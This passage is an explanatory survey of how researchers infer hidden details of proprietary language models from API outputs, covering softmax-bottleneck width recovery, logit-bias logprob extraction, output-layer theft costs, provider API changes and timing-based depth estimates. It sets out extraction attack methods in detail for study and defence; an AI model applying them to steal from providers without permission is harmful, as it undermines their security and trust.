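# What can be inferred about a proprietary language model from its API outputs

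## What providers hide and what an API returns

A proprietary language model is one that a company runs on its own servers and does not release. The company, called the provider, sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive its output. An endpoint is an address at which the provider or a reseller serves a named model. Researchers have spent about ten years working out how much of a model can be reconstructed from its output.

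Providers publish some facts about their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a context window (the most text the model can take in at once) of 1,050,000 tokens and an output limit of 128,000 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. But companies almost never publish the parameter count, which is the number of learned values inside the model (Nikolić, 2026, *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*).

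OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known justification for this silence. It cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons for withholding the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. Google withheld the size and architecture of its PaLM 2 model the same year. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains the two reasons: models are expensive to train, and a model is easier to attack when the attacker knows more about it. Nikolić suggests that providers also have an unstated motive. Parameter count largely determines what a model costs to run, so hiding it keeps outsiders from comparing that cost with the price.

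### One request, step by step

Suppose an airline has built a customer-service chatbot on a provider's model, and a passenger asks whether a bicycle can go on the flight.

The model receives more than the passenger's question. The airline's software puts a system prompt, a set of instructions the passenger cannot see, before the question. The provider also adds material, at least the markers that separate messages. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* gives an example in which the two input messages contain six words and two punctuation marks in total, but the usage record shows 19 input tokens. Anthropic warns developers in the notes to its software library that its API reformats each request before the model receives it, so the billed token count will not match the visible text.

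A tokenizer then splits the assembled text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which for GPT-4 has about 100,000 entries. This is the least secret step, since some providers publish their tokenizers.

Next the network's layers turn the token sequence into a single list of numbers, the hidden vector. Its length is the model's hidden dimension, or width. In the first LLaMA models, whose details Meta published, the width ranges from 4,096 to 8,192. The provider of a proprietary model keeps the width, the number of layers and all their weights secret.

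The output layer, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, multiplies the hidden vector and produces one raw score, or logit, per possible next token. The matrix is secret, and so is the full list of logits. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The logprob of a token is the natural logarithm of pᵢ. With a vocabulary of only three tokens, the first word of the airline's answer might come out like this:

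| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logprob | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.408 | 0.506 |
| No | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1.408 | 0.307 |
| It | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2.408 | 0.186 |

The logits of "Yes" and "No" differ by 1, and so do their logprobs. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change any probability. Logprobs therefore reveal the logits except for one unknown constant shared by all tokens, so a provider that returns many logprobs is returning something close to the raw output of the model's last layer.

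Decoding settings control how the system picks each token. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, and the last column shows how a temperature of 2 flattens the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "Yes" and "No" together reach 0.910, so "It" will never appear, however often the passenger asks. Logit bias lets a developer raise or lower the logits of specific tokens. Developers can adjust some of these settings on some models, but the passenger sees none of them. The system adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the computation for the next one. Many current models generate reasoning this way before they answer, and the provider withholds or summarises that reasoning.

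The last step is the safety filter, a separate program that blocks or changes inputs or outputs it scores as unsafe, though some filters act earlier, on the user's input. The model itself writes a trained refusal, because its training made that response likely. The two may look identical to the user. Providers keep the filter's rules and thresholds secret, along with most of the training behind the refusals.

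### What the user can observe

Only a few kinds of information remain available after this process. The table follows OpenAI's reference page, except for response time, which anyone can measure.

| Observable | What it contains | Hidden things that shape it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The tokens that decoding picked | Weights, system prompt, decoding settings |
| Logprobs, where offered | Up to 20 likely tokens per position, with their logprobs | Output layer, width |
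| Refusals and stop reasons | A refusal message, or a flag that a content filter removed something | Refusal training, safety filter |
| Token counts | Input, output, reasoning and cached tokens | Added instructions, amount of hidden reasoning |
| Response time | Delay before the first token and between tokens | Depth, size, hardware, caching |

Providers have been restricting access to logprobs. Carlini and colleagues worked with APIs that offered both logprobs and logit bias, and OpenAI and Google changed those APIs after the researchers disclosed their results. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes the usual commercial API as returning only the chosen token's logprob and offering no logit bias.

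OpenAI's API reference still lists logit bias and 20 logprobs per position, but warns that support varies by model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide tells developers to remove logprobs, temperature and nucleus sampling from any request in which the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting that turns reasoning off, so they return no logprobs, though smaller models in the family can. An outsider studying either of those two models can observe only its text, refusals, token counts and response times.

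### Three aims, and two ways to be right

People who query a model to learn about it have different goals. Some want a fact, such as its width or whether its system prompt contains a certain instruction. Some want its parameters, the numbers in its matrices. Others want to copy its behaviour by training a second model on its outputs, a practice known as distillation that some developers have allegedly pursued on a large scale. Press coverage tends to call all of this "stealing the model", but the goals differ greatly in difficulty. A fact may be a single number, and anyone with enough queries and a model to train can copy behaviour approximately. Parameters are much harder to recover, and *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) judges complete recovery impractical for models with billions of them.

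The standard terms for evaluating a copied model come from *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019). Accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the correct answer on the task. Fidelity is the probability that it gives the same answer as the original, over some chosen set of inputs. If the original is an image classifier that mistakes a wolf for a husky, an accurate copy answers "wolf" and a faithful copy answers "husky". A thief who wants a free substitute needs accuracy, while someone who plans to search the copy for weaknesses to use against the original needs fidelity, because the copy must reproduce the original's errors.

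Functional equivalence, the strictest form of fidelity, means that the copy and the original agree on every possible input. (Carlini and colleagues use "fidelity" for this strict case.) Even functional equivalence does not determine the parameters. In a network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x), doubling the weights and bias going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out changes nothing that a query could detect. Queries can at best identify a family of networks with identical outputs.

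A copy trained on the original model's answers tends to fall well short of equivalence. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the best copy reached only 93.4% fidelity, even though the copier had the original's full training data and training settings.

### From equation solving to language models

The modern literature begins with *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). The simplest case in the paper is logistic regression, which multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds a constant β, and converts the total into a confidence p between 0 and 1. The services studied returned p to high precision. Since ln(p / (1 − p)) equals the total, each query gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns (the weights and β), so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them.

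The attack worked on real services, against models the researchers had trained in their own accounts to stand in for victims' models. On Amazon's service, it produced an equivalent copy of a digit classifier in 70 seconds with 650 queries. Decision trees on the BigML service needed a different method, which took 1,150 queries for one tree and 4,013 for another. The obvious defence was to return only the predicted label, without confidence values, but Tramèr and colleagues could still match several kinds of model on more than 99% of inputs, using up to 100 times as many queries. Later restrictions on logprobs have had much the same effect, making extraction harder without preventing it.

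Researchers then turned to neural networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its slope can change where a neuron switches on or off. The slopes on either side of that boundary carry information about the neuron's weights. An early attack required the provider to return gradients, which describe how the output changes with the input. Jagielski and colleagues used only ordinary queries, estimating the slopes from small changes to the input, and recovered two-layer networks directly. Others extended the approach to deeper networks.

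Jagielski and colleagues also proved that no such method can work efficiently on every network. A network can contain a feature that responds to only a tiny fraction of inputs, which an outsider has to find by chance. For inputs with 256 possible values each, they construct a two-layer network 30 neurons wide that takes on the order of 10²⁴ queries to extract. This is a deliberately constructed worst case, and it does not explain why the method failed on language models.

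Carlini and colleagues list several obstacles to using the earlier attacks on ReLU networks against language models. Language models take discrete tokens as input, so an attacker cannot make the small input changes that reveal a slope. They mostly use functions other than ReLU, and they contain attention, normalisation and other components that the ReLU attacks cannot handle. They are also orders of magnitude larger than any network that researchers had extracted, and their APIs return numbers of limited precision. Carlini and colleagues worked from the output side instead and recovered the output layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond that layer.

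### How anyone knows the answer is right

In Tramèr's experiments, the researchers owned the victim models and could compare the copy with the original. The provider of a proprietary language model keeps the correct answer secret, so outsiders can't make that comparison. A method will return a number whether or not it is right, so published work relies on three kinds of check.

The best evidence for an inferred value is confirmation by the provider. Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission before testing five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed that the width they recovered was correct for all five. The researchers published the widths of three older models, which were 1,024, 2,048 and 1,536. At OpenAI's request, they withheld the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 that were still in service. Such confirmation is rare, and it depends on the goodwill of the provider, which has the most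 reason to stay silent.

More often, researchers test the method on open models, whose details are public, and assume it also works on closed ones. Ellis and colleagues tested theirs on 32 open models and estimated the width with an average error of 23%, getting four exactly right. Nikolić calibrated a size estimate on 19 open models, where it fitted well, then applied it to 21 closed models whose true sizes are not public, claiming only lower bounds. Such tests provide real evidence and an error rate, but their results apply to a closed model only to the extent that it resembles the open ones. The largest model in Ellis and colleagues' set has 30 billion parameters, and nobody outside the providers can say how much the strongest commercial models differ from the tested ones in size or design.

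The remaining check is to repeat the question, perhaps in different words or from another account, and see whether the answer stays the same. This is the weakest check because repetition exposes random error but not systematic error. When Carlini and colleagues measured GPT-2 Small, an open model with a width of 768, their method returned 757, give or take one. The model in practice uses only 757 of its dimensions, so more queries would only have increased confidence in that figure, and only the published specification showed the discrepancy. A provider could also create such an error on purpose. One defence that Carlini and colleagues describe pads the final layer with extra dimensions carrying random noise. In their demonstration, this made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide, and repeated measurements would agree on that wrong width.

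## Logits, hidden dimension and the output layer

A language model's output layer computes logits by simply multiplying the hidden vector from the earlier layers by a fixed matrix. Two research groups independently found that the number of dimensions in that vector could be inferred from the logits, and both published measurements of OpenAI models in early 2024.

### The softmax bottleneck

Write h for the hidden vector, d for its length (the model's width) and v for the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output layer W is then a matrix with v rows and d columns, and the logits are

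z = W h

Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the d columns of W, with the entries of h as the weights. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, v is 32,000 and d is 4,096, so each list contains 32,000 logits, but only 4,096 of them can vary freely. Researchers call this constraint the softmax bottleneck and first studied it as a limit on what a model can express.

A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens shows the effect. In the table below, the column headings give the rows of W, and each line gives the logits for one hidden vector.

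| Hidden vector | Token 1: (1, 0) | Token 2: (0, 1) | Token 3: (1, 1) | Token 4: (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 |

The third list of logits is twice the first plus three times the second. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two lists, because the hidden vector has only two entries. Someone who sees the logits but not W or h can still notice that two lists are enough to build all the others.

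The general statement is a short lemma. Collect the logits for n prompts as the columns of a matrix Q, and the n hidden vectors as the columns of a matrix H, so that Q = W H. The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a mixture of the others. Since W has only d columns,

rank(Q) ≤ d

The two sides are equal if W and H both have rank d, which requires at least d prompts. Either condition could fail. If every prompt given to the toy model produced a multiple of (1, 0), the rank would be 1 and the model would look narrower than it is. Carlini and colleagues consider such a failure very unlikely in a large model, since the hidden vectors from thousands of varied prompts would all have to lack a component in the same direction. With exact logits, the rank is therefore a lower bound on the width.

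APIs return lists of logprobs, which differ from the logits by an amount that is the same for every token but changes with each prompt. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) remove this amount in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* by subtracting each list's average from its entries. The centred lists still lie in a space of at most d dimensions, so the argument also holds for logprobs.

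Computers store logits with limited precision, and the rounding errors make every list look slightly independent of the rest. Both groups therefore use the singular value decomposition, a standard way to find perpendicular directions in a set of data and measure how strongly the data extend along each. These measurements are called singular values, and for the three lists in the table they are 6.48, 1.73 and 0. Rounding would turn the zero into a tiny positive number, so the researchers look for the point where the values drop sharply. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues saw no such drop until they had logits for more than 2,048 prompts. After that, extra prompts added no more large values.

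### Recovering logits from logprobs

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned logits for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI's API returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias of between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens. A large bias could push an unlikely token into the top five, so that the API returned its logprob.

That logprob is distorted, because the bias changes both the token's own score and the total that softmax divides by. Comparing the token with an unbiased one removes the distortion. Let R be a reference token that is already near the top, and add a bias B to another token i. If S is the sum of all the exponentials after the bias, the two logprobs that come back are

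y_R = z_R − ln S

y_i = z_i + B − ln S

Subtracting the second from the first cancels ln S and gives y_R − y_i = z_R − z_i − B, so

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

The version printed in Carlini and colleagues' paper has −B on the side of the logprobs. The sign should be +B, which follows from both their own expression for a biased logprob and the corresponding equation in Finlayson and colleagues' paper.

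The airline chatbot example can be used to check the formula. Its logits were 2 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 0 for "It". If the API shows only the top two tokens, "It" is hidden until a user adds a bias of 5 to it. The API then returns −0.066 for "It" and −3.066 for "Yes". The formula gives −3.066 + 0.066 + 5 = 2, which is the true difference between the logits for "Yes" and "It". With the printed sign, the result would be −8.

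One of the five places goes to the reference token, so each query reveals four new logits. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore requires 25,000 queries per prompt, and the procedure must be repeated for thousands of prompts. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would cost $512 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, assuming a width of 4,096. OpenAI's API sometimes returned different numbers for the same request, possibly because different machines ran copies of the model. Telling four such variants apart would have raised their estimate to $2,724.

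The bottleneck itself reduces the number of queries needed in two ways. Someone who wants only the width can ignore most of the vocabulary, because slightly more than d tokens are enough to show a rank of d. Once the space of possible outputs is known, a few logits also determine the rest. In the toy model, anyone who knows the first two lists and sees that a new one begins 2, 3 can fill in 5 and −1. Finlayson and colleagues calculated that this would reduce the queries needed for each further full output from 25,000 to about 800.

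Carlini and colleagues also tested how much an API could withhold before the logits became unrecoverable. In principle, one visible logprob is enough. Probabilities add up to one, so lowering the score of a hidden token slightly raises the probability of the visible one, by an amount that depends on the hidden token's share. These estimates agreed with the true logits to only about 6 bits, compared with 23 bits for the five-logprob method. With no logprobs at all, a user could still observe which token scored highest as the biases changed. The best version of this approach reached 18 bits but took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the five-logprob method. All of these methods needed a logit bias, and the five-logprob method also needed the bias to affect the returned logprobs. Providers have since restricted both features.

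### The measurements of 2024

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on open models, where they could read the logits directly and compare their estimate of the hidden dimension with the published value.

| Open model | Published width | Recovered width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
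| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

The method undercounts GPT-2 Small's hidden dimensions because of rounding. When Carlini and colleagues ran the model at 64-bit precision and inspected its hidden vectors directly, they found all 768 dimensions, but about a dozen were much weaker than the rest. The method counts only the dimensions that a model uses strongly enough to be detectable after rounding, and in five of the six models that count was within one of the specified number.

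Storing the weights at lower precision did not hide the model's width. Carlini and colleagues recovered the same width for LLaMA 7B, with the same number of queries, at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight.

They then turned to the five OpenAI models whose widths the company confirmed.

| OpenAI model | Width | Queries for the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
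| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Extracting the whole output layer costs more than finding the hidden dimension because it requires a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues extracted the layer from ada and babbage but not from the other three models, to protect those models' weights.

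Carlini and colleagues also used the saved ada and babbage data to infer how those models rescale the hidden vector just before the output layer. Most language models do this rescaling, commonly with LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a fixed offset that hides the loss. RMSNorm skips the subtraction. Subtracting the average response from all the responses cancels the offset, so the rank of a LayerNorm model's responses falls by one. Carlini and colleagues saw this drop in GPT-2, Pythia, ada and babbage, but not in LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm, or in Gopher-7B, an unreleased Google DeepMind model that combines RMSNorm with offsets and might have produced a false positive.

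### What "up to symmetries" means

The decomposition yields a count, and its leading directions also form a matrix with the same shape as W. Carlini and colleagues describe this as recovering the output layer "up to symmetries", meaning that the recovered matrix equals W multiplied by some unknown d × d matrix G.

The toy model shows why G stays unknown. If we double the first column of W, its rows become (2, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (2, −1). If we also halve the first entry of every hidden vector, (2, 3) becomes (1, 3), and the logits are still 2, 3, 5 and −1. No query can distinguish the two models. The same is true of any invertible mixing of the hidden dimensions, as long as the earlier layers undo it.

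In real transformers the earlier layers have less freedom to compensate, because the rescaling steps preserve only rotations and reflections. Carlini and colleagues used this to show that an outsider could in theory reduce the number of unknowns from d² to about half that. Their method requires solving a system of roughly d² equations, and they demonstrated it only on Pythia-14M, a very small model. They also proved that nobody can recover W exactly from outputs alone. They mention that knowing how the weights are stored might resolve the remaining ambiguity. Providers often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, and only one of the infinitely many candidates for W would consist entirely of values that such a format allows. Finding that candidate is computationally intractable in general, though perhaps not in every case.

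To check an extracted matrix, the researchers solved for the G that brought it closest to the true matrix, then measured the remaining error. G has far too few adjustable numbers to force a match. For LLaMA 7B, each column has 32,000 entries to match and 4,096 numbers to adjust. The remaining errors were between 0.00003 and 0.0006 on the open models, and 0.0005 and 0.0007 on ada and babbage, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix. Anyone without access to the true weights could not run this check on a matrix they had extracted.

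The method stops at the output layer because it depends on linearity. Logits lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace only because a fixed matrix produces them from a shorter hidden vector. The hidden vector comes from nonlinear functions, which don't preserve this structure. Carlini and colleagues wrote in a blog post that a single nonlinearity is enough to break the attack, and that it "probably" could not extend to a whole model. The output layer holds only a small share of a model's parameters, about 131 million (2%) in LLaMA 7B and 0.4% in LLaMA 65B.

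### Was gpt-3.5-turbo 4,096 wide?

Finlayson and colleagues measured a different version of gpt-3.5-turbo (0125), and no agreement with OpenAI kept them from publishing. Their paper is usually cited for the claim that the model had a width of 4,096, though that is not quite what they measured.

In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs and found that the singular values collapsed at an index between 4,600 and 4,650. They took this as an upper limit on the model's width, since errors in the data, from their own code or from OpenAI's system, would add spurious dimensions. If 504 of the outputs were corrupt, for example, a model 4,096 wide would seem to be 4,600 wide. Because widths are traditionally powers of two, they guessed 4,096, the nearest one below the measurement.

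The reasoning about errors is sound. Under the lemma, exact logits can't overstate the width, so an overestimate has to come from faulty data. The appeal to tradition is much weaker, because several models in this section have widths that aren't powers of two: GPT-2 Small (768), GPT-2 XL (1,600), OpenAI's own babbage-002 (1,536) and two of the four LLaMA models (5,120 and 6,656). The open models on which Finlayson and colleagues validated the method were also much smaller, with widths from 512 to 1,024.

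OpenAI confirmed Carlini and colleagues' figures, but this does not settle the question either, because the confirmation covers other versions of the model and the numbers are secret. Finlayson and colleagues also inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters for each token, because known models of width 4,096 do. This inference depends on the uncertain guess that gpt-3.5-turbo has the same width. OpenAI scheduled versions 1106 and 0125 to shut down in September and October 2026, so a new measurement is unlikely.

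### The output space as a signature

Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in using the same mathematics to identify which model produced an output. They use the term "image" for the set of all logit lists that a model can produce. In the toy model, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is always the first minus the second. The list (2, 3, 5, −1) could therefore have come from the toy model, but (2, 3, 4, −1) must have come from another model because its third logit is not the sum of the first two.

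A real model's image has thousands of dimensions inside a space of tens of thousands, and the images of two unrelated models barely overlap. To test whether a model produced a given output, an auditor collects enough of its outputs to describe its image and checks how closely a mixture of them can match the output in question. The auditor does not need to know the prompt. Finlayson and colleagues tried this on Pythia-70m, whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. An output from the copy saved at step 120,000 fitted that copy's image and no other, not even those of the copies saved just before and after.

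They proposed using the signature to find out what a provider has changed when a model begins to behave differently.

| What the outsider observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same image | No update |
| Different logits, same image | A new hidden prompt, or training that left the output layer alone |
| Image altered by a simple, low-rank amount | A LoRA update, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a small correction to the weights |
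| Different image | Full fine-tuning |

The second line of the table is the most useful to a customer, because it separates a change in instructions from a change in the model's final layer. The table follows from linear algebra, and the Pythia test supports the claim that images are sensitive to small changes in the weights. But Finlayson and colleagues did not test the table on a provider's actual update, and they left the method for detecting LoRA to future work.

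They also suggested using the image to check whether a company is secretly selling an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. A match would be strong evidence that it is, even if the company had added a hidden prompt to disguise the model. But slight fine-tuning changes the image, so a mismatch would be only weak evidence that it isn't.

The image can also reveal tokens that a model can never rank first. Token 1 in the toy model has the row (1, 0), halfway between the rows of tokens 3 and 4. Its logit is always the average of theirs, so it can never be the highest on its own. Before this work, finding such tokens seemed to require access to the output layer.

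These uses led Finlayson and colleagues to argue that providers did not need to change their APIs. They reasoned that knowing the width would not help a competitor build a better model, while the ability to detect unannounced changes would give customers a reason to trust the service. Carlini and colleagues instead treated the leak as a vulnerability and reported it to the providers before publishing. But they also saw no immediate practical consequence of learning the output layer, and left open whether such extraction is any worse for a provider than distillation.

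### What the providers changed

Providers have restricted their APIs to keep these details secret. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped returning logprobs for the tokens of the user's own prompt, which had made it possible to read many positions from one query. Carlini and colleagues had known of the underlying weakness since 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it could be exploited on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic did not need to change its API because it had never offered logit bias.

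OpenAI kept both logit bias and logprobs but stopped the bias from affecting the returned logprobs. A developer in the company's forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* noticed that a bias still affected which token the model picked but no longer changed the logprobs. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user reported that the list of top logprobs had grown from 5 tokens to 20 at about the same time.

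The longer list reveals less than the old one did. Previously, a user could choose which tokens to see and so, over many queries, obtain the scores of thousands of tokens for the same prompt. Now the prompt alone determines which 20 tokens appear, and a table of logits for any 20 tokens has a rank of at most 20, whatever the model's width. According to OpenAI's reference page, the API also returns −9999 in place of the logprob if the model picks a token outside the 20 most likely, so forcing an unlikely token into the answer doesn't reveal its score.

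The change made extraction about ten times more expensive, according to Carlini and colleagues, but not impossible, since a user can still apply biases and observe which token is chosen. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that a simple version of the logprob-free approach would cost $16,384, compared with $512 before the change. Rate limits, added noise and misuse detection are also more effective against an attack this expensive. Removing logit bias would have been more effective, but developers use it to block unwanted words and to keep answers in a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of those uses and still prevent the attack.

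The spread of reasoning models has since narrowed access further. A current OpenAI help page still describes logit biases from −100 to 100, but only "on supported Chat Completions models", which are some of the models available through an older interface that OpenAI no longer recommends for new projects. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quoted an API error stating that reasoning models do not support logprobs, though GPT-5.1 still returned some. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models adds GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to the models whose reasoning developers cannot switch off. The published methods for extracting the output layer cannot work on a model that offers neither logprobs nor logit bias. Ellis and colleagues have since estimated widths without logit bias, though with much larger errors.

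The same restrictions have made it impractical to run the audit that Finlayson and colleagues proposed. Checking a model's image requires full outputs, which customers can no longer get from the restricted APIs at a reasonable price.

### Changing the model instead of the API

A provider could also remove the bottleneck. The leak exists because the vocabulary is larger than the hidden dimension and the logits are a linear function of the hidden vector.

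Carlini and colleagues considered splitting the output layer in two. The first part would expand the hidden vector beyond the size of the vocabulary, and the second would compute the logits from a nonlinear function of the result. The logits could then span the whole space, so their rank would not reveal the width. The obstacle is size, since with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the second part alone would need more than 10 billion parameters, more than all of LLaMA 7B.

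Finlayson and colleagues pointed instead to models that read and write bytes. There are only 256 possible bytes, far fewer than the width of any large model, so the logits of a byte-level model have no bottleneck and their rank reveals only the vocabulary size. Such models exist and perform well, and they avoid some other problems of large vocabularies. But a provider would have to train a new model to adopt the design, which made this the most expensive defence Finlayson and colleagues considered.

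The easiest change is to make the model look wider than it is, which a provider can do after training by adding columns to W, as Carlini and colleagues demonstrated on GPT-2 Small. The extra columns are perpendicular to the real ones and must be weak enough not to affect the model's answers but strong enough to look like genuine dimensions. This hides the true hidden dimension but does not remove the low-rank structure that revealed it.

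### Later work on low-rank logits

Research since 2024 has examined whether this linear structure extends beyond the single text position that the softmax bottleneck concerns. For *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built large tables in which each row stands for a prompt and the columns hold the logits along many possible responses. They found that most rows were approximately linear combinations of a small number of others. The bottleneck does not guarantee this, since each new response could in principle add up to d new dimensions. Golowich et al. were also able to generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. This structure is approximate, unlike the exact limit that W imposes, but it suggests that logits have regularities well beyond those caused by the shape of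 the last layer.

*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Basri and Jacobs that the rank limit set by the hidden dimension does not restrict the top *k* logits for any reasonable *k*. A short list of top logprobs therefore reveals little about a model's width, but it can carry a good deal of other information.

Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple measured how much of that information concerns the input. They showed a model an image, asked whether it contained a certain object, and requested a one-word reply. Then they trained linear classifiers to predict other facts about the image from the logits for the first word of the reply. They tested three open models on two sets of images, one of computer-generated scenes with coloured shapes and one of ordinary photographs.

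Fedzechkina and colleagues also made blurred and noisy versions of the images, which can change the model's answer. The logits for "Yes" and "No" alone gave some indication of the type and severity of the damage, but almost none about the objects in the scene. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a classifier given only those two logits identified the object's colour with 14% accuracy, compared with 12% for guessing. A classifier given a few dozen of the highest logits reached 84%, about the same as one with access to the model's internal state. The classifiers also identified properties not mentioned in the question, such as an object's size or material, and some facts about other objects in the background.

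To imitate a commercial API, they then hid all but the 20 highest logits for each query. Accuracy on colour fell to 48% for Qwen3-VL-8B and ranged from 36% to 56% across the three models, still well above chance. Details unrelated to the question became much harder to recover. When the question was about something else, several hundred Qwen logits predicted with 92% accuracy whether a photograph contained a person. Accuracy with only the top 20 was 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

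Unlike the leak that OpenAI and Google fixed, this one exposes the input instead of the weights, and exploiting it requires no logit bias and far fewer queries. On two of the tasks, classifiers did better than chance after 100 labelled examples and improved little after about 5,000, whereas finding the width of ada took millions of queries. The leak would matter where an application gives a model something the user is not meant to see and passes the logprobs on to the user. The attacker would also need labelled examples from the same model, answering the same kind of question. All three models in the study have between 7 and 11 billion parameters, and Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated the limit of 20 without querying a commercial service.

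## Width, depth and parameter count under restricted APIs

A transformer's depth is the number of layers its hidden vector passes through. In a dense model, each token uses all of the model's parameters. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few. The parameters a token uses are called active parameters. The total parameter count largely determines how much memory a model needs, while the active parameter count largely determines how much computation it does per token.

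Width alone therefore says little about size. Four of the open models that Ellis and colleagues studied have the same width:

| Model | Width | Depth | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 16 | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2,048 | 36 | 3.1 billion | 3.1 billion |
| OLMoE | 2,048 | 16 | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 2,048 | 48 | 30.5 billion | 3.4 billion |

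Llama 3.2 1B and OLMoE also have the same depth and nearly the same active count, yet OLMoE is more than five times larger.

For a dense model built like Llama 3, with vocabulary size v, width d and depth L, the total is approximately

P ≈ 2vd + 13Ld²

The first term counts the parameters in the token input and output matrices, and the second counts those in the layers. Llama 3.1 8B has v = 128,256, d = 4,096 and L = 32, which gives 1.05 + 6.98 = 8.03 billion, the correct total. The multiplier 13 depends on the proportions inside each layer, which a provider can also keep secret. For Qwen 3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the same formula with the true width and depth gives 3.2 billion, about a tenth of the real total. This error matters because many people believe the leading proprietary models are also MoE models.

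### Width from one logprob per token

The 2024 methods used logit bias to choose which tokens' scores the API returned. Ellis and colleagues designed NightVision for APIs that lack logit bias and return only the logprob of the token the model generated. Each logprob is one entry in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each token. The model's width still limits the rank of this table, but the table is hard to fill in because the user can't choose which entry the API returns.

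NightVision fills the table by sending the same prompt many times at a high temperature, so that the model picks different tokens and reveals a different entry each time. A column is only useful if its token has appeared under every prompt in the final table. Detecting a width of 4,096 requires more than 4,096 such tokens and at least as many prompts, and the rarer tokens appear only after a very large number of attempts. NightVision therefore uses prompts that make the next token unusually hard to predict.

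In NightVision's table, the measured strength of the dimensions fades gradually instead of dropping sharply at the true width. The method therefore uses the bend in the curve as its estimate and rounds up to a multiple of 128, because real widths are almost always multiples of 128. With too few samples, the bend appears below the true width. For Llama 3.1 8B, even the most samples placed it somewhere between 1,655 and 3,077, well below the true width of 4,096.

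### Depth from response time

Before a model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. In each layer, a mechanism called attention compares the prompt's tokens with one another, so for long prompts the work per layer grows with the square of the prompt's length. Ellis and colleagues model the response time as

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

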